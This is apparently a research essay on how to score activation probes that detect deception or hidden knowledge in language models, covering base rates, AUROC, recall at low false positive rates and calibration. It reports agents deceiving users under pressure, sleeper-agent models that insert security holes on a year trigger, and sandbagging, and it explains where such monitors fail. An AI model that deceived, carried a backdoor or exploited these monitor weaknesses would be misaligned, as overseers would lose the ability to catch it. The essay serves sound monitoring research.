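With a recall of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.96, the false positive rate on honest replies could be as high as 80%. It would be about 20% if the scores of honest and deceptive replies followed bell curves of equal width. The lowest recall and the lowest AUROC may come from different test sets, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Someone who used the probe on a trading agent should therefore not count on a false positive rate of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising, but write that "current performance is insufficient as a robust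 defence against deception".

### The base-rate sum

Suppose the 1% false positive rate does hold and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. A probe with 95% recall flags 95 of the deceptive transcripts and 999 of the honest ones, so 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. Raising recall to 99% barely helps, because 99 correct flags out of 1,098 is still about 9%.

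With π for the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of deception before the flag multiplied by r/f, where r is the probe's true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. Here, 1 in 1,000 transcripts is deceptive and r/f is 95, so the odds are 1/999 × 95, or about 0.095. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, r/f would have to be 999, so even a probe that caught every deceptive transcript would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

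The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and added pressure through conflicting orders, broken tools or threats. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with what it had seen and done, and counted materially misleading reports as deceptive regardless of intent. Among the runs the judge could decide, Gemini 3.1 Pro was deceptive in 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 2.2% and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. Zero in 472 is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, and the rate in ordinary use may be lower because these tasks were designed to provoke deception.

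The precision of a probe with 95% recall varies greatly over this range:

| Share of deceptive transcripts | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 99% | 99.9% |
| 24.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure) | 97% | 99.7% |
| 2.2% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under pressure) | 68% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |

A precision of 9% can be good enough for choosing which transcripts people review. Reviewers would read 1,094 transcripts instead of 100,000 and still find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The same probe would be a problem if each flag automatically shut down a user's agent, because 999 of the 1,094 shutdowns would be mistaken.

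The probe's AUROC is the same in every row of the table. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, presents AUROC's independence from the base rate as an advantage, because the study compares models with different error rates. That is fair for comparing how well probes rank calls. The study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the base rate because random scores give an area equal to the share of faulty calls. To compare models, it divides the area by that share, but this makes the maximum score depend on the model's error rate. A perfect probe has an area of 1, so it would score 2 on a model that gets half its calls wrong and 10 on a model that gets a tenth of them wrong.

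AUROC also hides how well a probe does at very low false positive rates, as it did for monitor D, because rates from 0 to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area. One probe might give its highest scores to 1% of the honest transcripts and its next highest to all the deceptive ones, for an AUROC of 0.99. A second might give its highest scores to 95% of the deceptive transcripts and random lower scores to everything else, for an AUROC of 0.975. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, at least nine in ten of the first probe's flags are wrong at any threshold. The second probe can catch 95% of the deceptive transcripts with no false alarms, despite its lower AUROC.

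### An argument from privacy research

Privacy researchers had this argument a few years earlier about membership inference attacks, which are used to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. They have the same balanced accuracy, but A exposes one person in 1,000 with certainty, while B is practically useless.

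Real attacks showed the same problem. One simple attack labels an image as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against an ordinary image classifier, its balanced accuracy was 60%. But of the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be members, only 48% were members, while the 1% it ranked least likely were all non-members. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which poses little threat to privacy, and its recall was zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Another published attack had a balanced accuracy of only 53.5% but did better at low false positive rates.

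Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the whole curve on logarithmic axes. False positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the width of a linear axis, whereas on a logarithmic axis the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. They prefer recall and the false positive rate to precision because the share of records that are members is usually unknown. The base rate of deception is usually unknown too, but a reader who assumes one can calculate precision from recall and the false positive rate.

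*PSA*, a forum post by a writer with a background in privacy research, asked alignment researchers to report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Its example was a set of probes from Anthropic, which had trained "sleeper agent" models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A probe built from two short texts, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI, predicted the unsafe behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. The post argued that when scores are this close to the maximum, AUROC doesn't help researchers judge whether a new probe is better. Readers could estimate recall at a 1% false positive rate from the published plots, but not at 0.1%.

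Monte M, a member of the sleeper-agent team, agreed that the field could use better standard metrics for rare events with serious consequences, and replied with a logarithmic plot and a table of recall at the three suggested rates. Anthropic had already calculated false positive rates separately for coding questions and ordinary ones and reported the worse result, so that a low rate on ordinary questions could not hide a high one on code. Its main worry, however, was that the training which created the sleeper agents may have made their bad behaviour unusually easy to detect.

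The analogy with privacy works better for some uses of a probe than for others. Suppose a probe catches only 5% of lies but almost never flags an honest reply. If a model lies 100 times and the catches are independent, the probe has an over 99% chance of catching at least one lie, and one confirmed lie may be enough to start an investigation. Recall at a very low false positive rate is the right metric for that purpose. But if a single lie could do the damage, the probe offers little protection, because it would miss 19 lies out of 20.

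### How many honest examples it takes

Measuring recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% requires many honest transcripts. If a probe flags none of n honest transcripts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. With 10,000 transcripts, a true rate of 0.1% gives ten false alarms on average, but chance could easily produce four or sixteen. Transcripts from the same scenario also tend to resemble each other, so 3,000 variations on one insider-trading story provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate cases.

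Many deception test sets are much smaller than this. One of the ten that Natarajan and colleagues used has 27 honest replies, so a single false alarm means a false positive rate of 3.7%. Ordinary chat is easy to collect in large amounts, which is a good practical reason to set a threshold on it, but the resulting false positive rate describes ordinary chat, not the honest replies in the test set.

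Zhang and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested probes on their agents' transcripts. They ran transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. These probes measure what GLM-4.7-Flash represents about a transcript, not the internal state of the agent that wrote it. The three probes targeted falsification (explicit false claims), concealment and evasive wording. A combined detector flagged a run if any of the three did.

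| Detector | Deceptive / other runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsification probe | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined detector | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe's AUROC is in the same range as those of the Llama probes, but at the 1% setting it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs, a recall of 18.9%. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that a high AUROC does not ensure high recall under a strict limit on false alarms. With so few runs, though, the recall figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for this one is about 9% to 34%.

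The percentages at the top of the recall columns are also per turn, while recall is per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if 1% of honest turns set off the probe independently, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one false alarm. That can't have happened here if the AUROC was calculated on whole runs, because by the inequality above, at most 2.6% of honest runs can have scored above the 1% threshold. In that case, either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used to set the threshold were unlike those in the test. Reviewers usually have to deal with whole runs, so a false positive rate per run would be more useful to them.

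### When the better method depends on the metric

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether a probe trained with only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour should use all the available negative examples or keep the two classes balanced. They trained spam detectors on emails, as a stand-in for rarer and worse behaviour, and tested them on emails and text messages. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives improved results on emails by 0.045 in AUROC and 0.093 in recall at a 1% false positive rate. On text messages, they raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031, so whether a researcher would recommend them for unfamiliar data depends on which metric the researcher reports.

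Both differences are small, and they are averages over the five probes with the highest AUROC, a selection that favours AUROC over the other metric. Tyagi and Heimersheim call the text-message results inconclusive, which seems right. On MASK, which tests whether models stay honest under pressure, the extra negatives improved both metrics.

The choice of scoring rule can also affect advice to regulators. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well an outside auditor could detect lies by four large models, given different amounts of access to their internals. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, and deeper access added little. More access was not always better on kinds of lies that the auditor's probe had not seen in training. These conclusions are based on AUROC. Deeper access could improve recall at a 1% false positive rate while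 hardly changing AUROC, so an auditor who may raise only a few false alarms needs to know its effect on that recall.

### What the activations encode

Some researchers choose AUROC because they are not trying to build a monitor. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) wanted to measure how well a model's internal representations separate lies from honest replies, which does not require a threshold. They acknowledge that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false alarms, and leave that to later work.

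Their results partly support them. They also report recall at a threshold of 0.5. On one test, where models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, three probes had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.62, and recalls of 96%, 39% and 0%. The probes ranked replies about equally well, and most of the difference in recall came from where their scores fell relative to the threshold. On a different test, another probe had a recall of 100% and an AUROC of 0.54, so it must have flagged at least 45% of the honest replies. Recall without a false positive rate is worse than AUROC for almost any purpose.

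The AUROC of a probe trained on other data depends both on what the activations encode and on whether the direction the probe learned is right for the new data. In the hardest test, models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on other data and applied to activations after a follow-up question had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.12 at two depths in the network. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of the follow-up activations from that test and evaluated it on the other half, they got 0.94 and 0.95, so the activations did encode the information needed to detect the false denials.

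*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found the same thing in two insider-trading tests and a sandbagging test. A probe trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on each test's own data had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only 100 dimensions of the activations. So the argument for AUROC holds for probes trained and tested on the same kind of data, if control tasks rule out trivial explanations for their success.

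### Rankings that come out backwards

Some AUROCs on new datasets are well below 0.5. In the contest, for example, the did-you-lie probe scored 0.338 for Gemma. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard pair of instructions on ten datasets, then tried 16 pairs that target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Test set (Gemma 2 9B) | AUROC, standard instructions | AUROC, best of the specific pairs |
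| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

With about 200 replies in the last dataset, 0.374 is about three standard errors below 0.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the dangerous-knowledge test, Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 for nearly every probe. Their logistic probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.84 across four datasets and two depths, but the average was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from a probe that learned nothing. Averaging AUROCs hides inversions because strong rankings in the right and wrong directions cancel out.

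An inverted ranking counts heavily against the claim that the probe detects deception as such, because a deception detector should give lies the higher scores in every setting. The probe tracks something that correlates with lying in its training data and with honesty in the new data. The inversion doesn't show that the model lacks the information or has hidden it, since reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88.

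Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. That is possible, but the probe may instead have partly learned to detect suspicious content. It would then rank the replies in the denial test backwards without representing lies at all, because the lie looks harmless and the honest reply admits to knowing something dangerous. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe may count truth-telling as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company, and the probe flags its truthful answer. The results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) are consistent with this suspicion. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattering lies and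 on data designed to separate what is true from what the user expects.

A small experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a confusion arises. Jayabahu trained a model to play a game in which it knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report the bit truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − a.

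For a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value of the bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt. The experiment still shows that a probe can have an AUROC near zero even when the information is perfectly readable. In a second test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Jayabahu could not tell from the ally results which probe would fail.

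The natural remedy is to train on situations in which the competing explanations disagree. Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they fear and use a probe made for it. To support their claim that well-matched probes substantially reduce the burden of false positives, the researchers cite the rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 in the last row of the table. AUROC can't support that claim. If the scores for honest and deceptive transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.697 means a recall of about 5.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. With one deceptive transcript in 1,000, fewer than one flag in 150 would be correct.

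## Hidden factual knowledge measured by ranking answers

Researchers also train probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, and some conclude that language models contain factual knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers, even when no deception is involved. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defined this hidden knowledge and reported that three open language models had on average 40% more knowledge internally than they expressed. That figure depends on a metric that counts how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

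### Knowledge as a share of answer pairs

For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, and W a set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring function S gives each answer a number, with higher meaning more likely correct. (It rates answers, whereas a scoring rule rates the forecaster.) Knowledge of the question, relative to S, is

K(q; S) = (1 / |A||W|) × the number of pairs (a, w) with S(q, a) > S(q, w)

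where a is a correct answer and w a wrong one. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, though the experiments used one phrasing each. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

On the answers to a single question, K is the same as AUROC, except that ties count as half in AUROC and zero in K. Gekhman and colleagues describe the two measures only as conceptually related.

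An external scoring function may use only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, while an internal one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. Nobody can try every external function, so the study used three:

- the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities
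- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), for which the model sees the question with a proposed answer and has to reply A for correct or B for incorrect

P(True) is the probability of A when A and B are the only options, so it ranks answers in the same order as the logit margin between the two letters. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with this margin as an untrained baseline.

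Suppose a model has four candidate answers to a question, one of them correct:

| Candidate | How often the model generates it | Internal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer 1 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Correct answer | 25% | 0.45 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer 3 | 5% | 0.05 |

The model is right 25% of the time if it samples its answers, and never if it always gives the most probable one. Generation probability ranks the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones, so K = 2/3 and K* = 0. The internal score ranks it above all three, so K = 1 and K* = 1. If generation probability is the only external function, the model has hidden knowledge, with an absolute gap of 1/3 and a relative gap of 50%. But if P(True) is included and also ranks the correct answer first, the model has no hidden knowledge by this definition, even though it samples a wrong answer three times out of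 four. The definition compares internal and external ways of scoring answers, so the answers the model generates affect the result only indirectly.

K also ignores how much higher the correct answer scores than the wrong ones. A model that generates the correct answer 26% of the time and the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 24% of the time is wrong 74% of the time, but has perfect knowledge by both measures.

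### What the study did

The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and they also drew 1,000 random samples. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the reference answer, so they added it by hand.

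A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference. Checking for an exact match would have missed at least 60% of the correct answers because their wording differed from the reference. A manual check found that Qwen rejected almost no correct answers, but about 9% of the answers it accepted for questions about manufacturers were wrong.

The internal function was a probe, a logistic regression on the activations from one layer after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. The training set had 2,000 questions that the model normally answers correctly. For each question, the researchers paired the model's usual correct answer with a wrong one, which they obtained by making the sampling more random. With this pairing, the probe could not reduce its error by learning which questions are easy.

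The probe had higher K and K* than all three external functions for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. If the overall average of 40% weights the models equally, the gap for Mistral was about 49%. P(True) was the best external function throughout.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

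| Candidate | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but all its outputs are below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject every answer, including both correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. P(True) would accept both correct answers and two wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The probe does better again on the Brier score (0.190 against 0.319). K is a reasonable choice if the claim is that the activations contain the information, since a user could move the threshold. It doesn't show that a user could determine from the probe's output whether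 a single answer is right.

### Ranking within a question and across questions

Many studies of probes pool the answers to all their questions and compute one AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. If every answer to the first question is scored 1 and every answer to the second is scored 0, the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score.

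The effect grows with the number of questions. If all questions have the same numbers of right and wrong answers, a pooled AUROC over 1,700 questions takes only 1 in 1,700 of its pairs from within a question. The other pairs compare a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another, and a score can do well on them by tracking either individual answers or only how easy each question is. K compares only answers to the same question, so it is a much better basis for saying that a model knows a particular fact.

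The difference matters when a model answers a question several times and has to choose among its answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) tested a method that weights each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. The table shows averages over nine models and four sets of questions. "Responses saved" is the reduction in responses needed, compared with an unweighted vote of equal accuracy.

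| Confidence measure | Responses saved | Pairs ordered correctly within a question | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the response | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Stated, yes or no | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

ECE, the Brier score and the within-question measure each rank a different one of the four measures first. Only the within-question measure gives first place to the one that saves the most, and it also ranks all four in the order of their savings. This match is suggestive, but with four measures it would happen by chance one time in 24.

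Zhou and colleagues compared both kinds of ranking on maths and science questions, using five models and four ways of computing certainty from token probabilities. In every combination, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, certainty was close to chance at identifying right answers to a given question. Part of the difference may arise because the comparison between questions averages certainty over many responses, which reduces noise, while the comparison within a question uses single responses.

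### How large is a 40% gap?

A relative gap of 40% could mean a rise in K from 0.1 to 0.14 or from 0.7 to 0.98. The first would correct about 4% of the pairs the external function got wrong, and the second would correct 93%. Averaging percentages over models and relations also gives more weight to cases where the external score is low. Readers therefore need both values of K as well as the relative gap.

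Gekhman and colleagues report both relative and absolute figures for a practical test in which the probe picks the model's final answer from 1,000 samples.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
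| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

The probe improves accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the sample with the highest generation probability, which requires no access to activations, gains 1.1 of those points. The test does not include P(True), the strongest external function, so the part of the gain that needs activations may be smaller than the remaining 1.4 points.

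Gemma has by far the largest gap in K, at 57% against Llama's 14%, but it gains only 1.0 point from the probe, while Llama gains 3.3. K averages over all pairs, including those far down the list, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. A probe can therefore raise K a good deal by moving correct answers above many wrong ones, without often moving them to the top. Using the gap in K to predict which model would benefit most from a probe would give the wrong answer.

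Inside-Out at least uses the same metric on both sides of its comparison. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and report that the models encode rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but express them only 54% of the time. The 84% is a probe's score, while the 54% is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values of the two are not comparable, and rely on ranks in their analysis. Subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, because the largest model answers 92% of the questions about common facts correctly but has a probe score of only 72%, which would imply that it expresses more than it encodes.

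### From ordering answers to knowing them

Inside-Out found that in 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain this, because a random score would put a given answer first less than 0.5% of the time on the spouse questions, which had roughly 220 different candidates each. The probe also can't have simply learned how likely the model is to generate an answer, because these answers were extremely unlikely.

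The probe may, however, have learned something about the answers' wording. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) warns that correctness often correlates with an answer's length or phrasing, and that probes can exploit this. In the training data for Inside-Out, every correct answer matched the dataset's own wording, while the wrong answers came from unusually random sampling. The reference answers that the researchers later added by hand also used the dataset's wording. A probe that somewhat favors tidy names in that style would rank these answers higher. One could test how much this matters by adding wrong names from the same dataset, such as other people's spouses, and counting how often the probe ranks them first.

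Even without such a shortcut, ranking an answer first is closer to recognising it than to recalling it. A model might reject the wrong candidates because it knows whom those people married, or prefer a name that fits the person's country and period. Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking all the candidates for one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact than judging answers one at a time, and that seems right. The test's difficulty still depends on the candidates. If the Volvo question had offered only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the scoring functions would have had a K of 1. The study made the test harder by drawing wrong answers from the model's own samples.

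K* is the more natural measure of fully knowing an answer, but it is sensitive to labelling errors, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge. The judge mislabelled 0.24% of answers to the manufacturer questions. With 200 candidates per question, that would be about one error for every two questions, and a single error can change K* from 1 to 0. The same error barely changes K, which is a good reason to use K as the main measure.

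Other studies test different parts of the claim. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe on a model's own activations predicts the model's errors better than a probe on another model's activations. If both do equally well, the signal may reflect which questions are hard for models in general. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses no probe. It concludes from 4 million responses by 13 models that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95 to 98% of the facts in its benchmark, and that many of their errors are failures of recall. Letting a model reason before it answers recovers some of those facts. This supports the idea that models encode facts they fail to state, and does so in much stronger models than the three in Inside-Out. However, someone who sees only the outputs can still find the facts that appear after reasoning.

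### A forecasting model judged by three metrics

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about confidence in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their main model, EF-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events, and it gives each answer with a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to estimate the same probability, then compared the probe's estimates with the model's stated ones on 302 questions with ten responses each.

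The probe had a much lower ECE than the stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093) but no advantage in AUROC (0.756 against 0.758). The stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.190, while the probes' Brier scores appear only in a heat map. The probe's Brier score is probably better too, because the probe is better calibrated. Perfectly recalibrating the stated confidence would lower its Brier score by at least 0.093², or about 0.009, since the average squared gap can't be smaller than the square of the average gap.

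So for this model, the evidence of hidden knowledge comes from calibration. When EF-8B states about 93% confidence, it is right 70% of the time, and when it states about 75%, it is right 44% of the time. As with monitor A, recalibrating on past results would remove much of the error without any access to activations. The probe learned from labelled outcomes, so a fair comparison would also use them to recalibrate the stated confidence.

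The pattern differs for other models. In the maths rows below, the external figures are the best of several measures, some recalibrated. The forecasting rows use the model's stated confidence, unadjusted.

| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, external | ECE, probe | ECE, external |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EF-8B, forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
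| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, maths | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

In the last row, the probe has the better AUROC but the worse ECE, the opposite of what one would expect from the EF-8B result. The AUROC advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash is also uncertain. The model's written reasoning often contains a draft of the answer, and when Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the advantage shrank to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, a similar check left a clear advantage of 0.110.

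All these AUROCs are pooled over questions, so a probe can score well on EF-8B by predicting which questions the model will get right, without any information about which answer is right. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reaches an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten responses to a question share that prompt, so the probe gives them all the same score, and its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5.

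Some of that ability may come from the news articles in the prompt. EF-8B is right about 90% of the time when the articles mention the correct answer, about 30% of the time when they don't, and 37% of the time overall. Given those figures, a detector that only checked whether the answer was in the articles would have an AUROC of about 0.63. This makes the result a different kind of evidence from Inside-Out's, where the probe had to choose between answers to the same question, but it isn't a reason to avoid using the probe to decide which forecasts to trust.

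Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, yet the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. The probe picks up an influence that the reasoning leaves out. But anyone can find the same influence by comparing the stated probabilities with and without the article, and an explanation that omits an article is a lie only if the model believes the explanation is false.

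## A model that answers yes to everything

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises and answered YES every time. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that a probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and that the model's own logit margin between YES and NO did so with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but the answers didn't reflect it because the threshold between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Comparing the probe's AUROC only with the model's accuracy would overstate how much information was missing from the output.

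### The task and the held-out structures

The problems come from 30 logical structures, each with 8 to 16 steps of deduction. Every structure appears in 20 subject areas, which makes 600 problems. The model reads a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and must reply with only YES or NO.

Each problem has one trial with the true conclusion and one with an altered version. A language model wrote the altered versions under instructions to change one thing, and an independent check tested whether each new conclusion failed to follow. Of the 600 altered conclusions, 527 flip a negation, 46 name the wrong entity, and 27 swap parts of the sentence. One swap turns a claim that the application builds and the module counts as tested into a claim that the module builds and the application counts as tested. The researchers also made 503 altered conclusions with fixed rules, in case the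 language model had left a recognisable style. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too.

The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested every structure, because a random split of the trials would have put problems very similar to the test problems into the training data. They also used only the training structures to choose the layer, and chose layer 18 all 30 times. The AUROC was at least 0.90 on every structure, and still 0.897 on 73 altered conclusions that used almost the same words as the true ones.

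### Why every answer was YES

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Every margin was positive, as expected, because the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and the lowest of 1,200 draws from a bell curve is usually only a little more than three below the average. Valid conclusions still tended to have larger margins than altered ones, so the model had the same problem as monitor A.

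Villuri and colleagues corrected the answers by fitting a new threshold, which they again tested only on held-out structures. The fitted threshold was 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if YES gets at least 95% of the probability the model divides between the two words. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. No threshold could have done much better, because an AUROC of 0.887 would allow an accuracy of about 80% if the margins for valid and altered conclusions followed bell curves of equal width. On the same assumption, the model's log loss before the correction was about 1.3, nearly twice that of a coin flip, because the model gave YES over 90% of the probability even for a typical altered conclusion.

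Putting the threshold at the median margin also gives 81.0% and needs no labelled trials. It works only because the researchers knew half of the conclusions were valid. If 95% had been valid, the same rule would have rejected at least 47% of the valid ones. The fitted threshold depends on the wording of the prompt. On a different phrasing, it was 77 to 83% accurate where the offsets were similar, and 63 to 75% accurate where they differed by two standard deviations.

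Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 81.4%, about the same as the fitted threshold. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but the AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). So the examples mostly shifted the threshold and taught the model little about logic. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

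To test how far this account generalises, the researchers varied the wording, answer labels and option order across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a model that gives the same answer to every question scores 50% on balanced data, whatever information it contains. Stronger evidence for the account is that, for each model, the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy.

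The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any instruction tuning, so training it to please people didn't create the offset.

### Changing the metric and the access at once

| Qwen3-0.6B | Model's output | Probe on activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, original threshold | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | – |
| AUROC | 0.887 | 0.964 |

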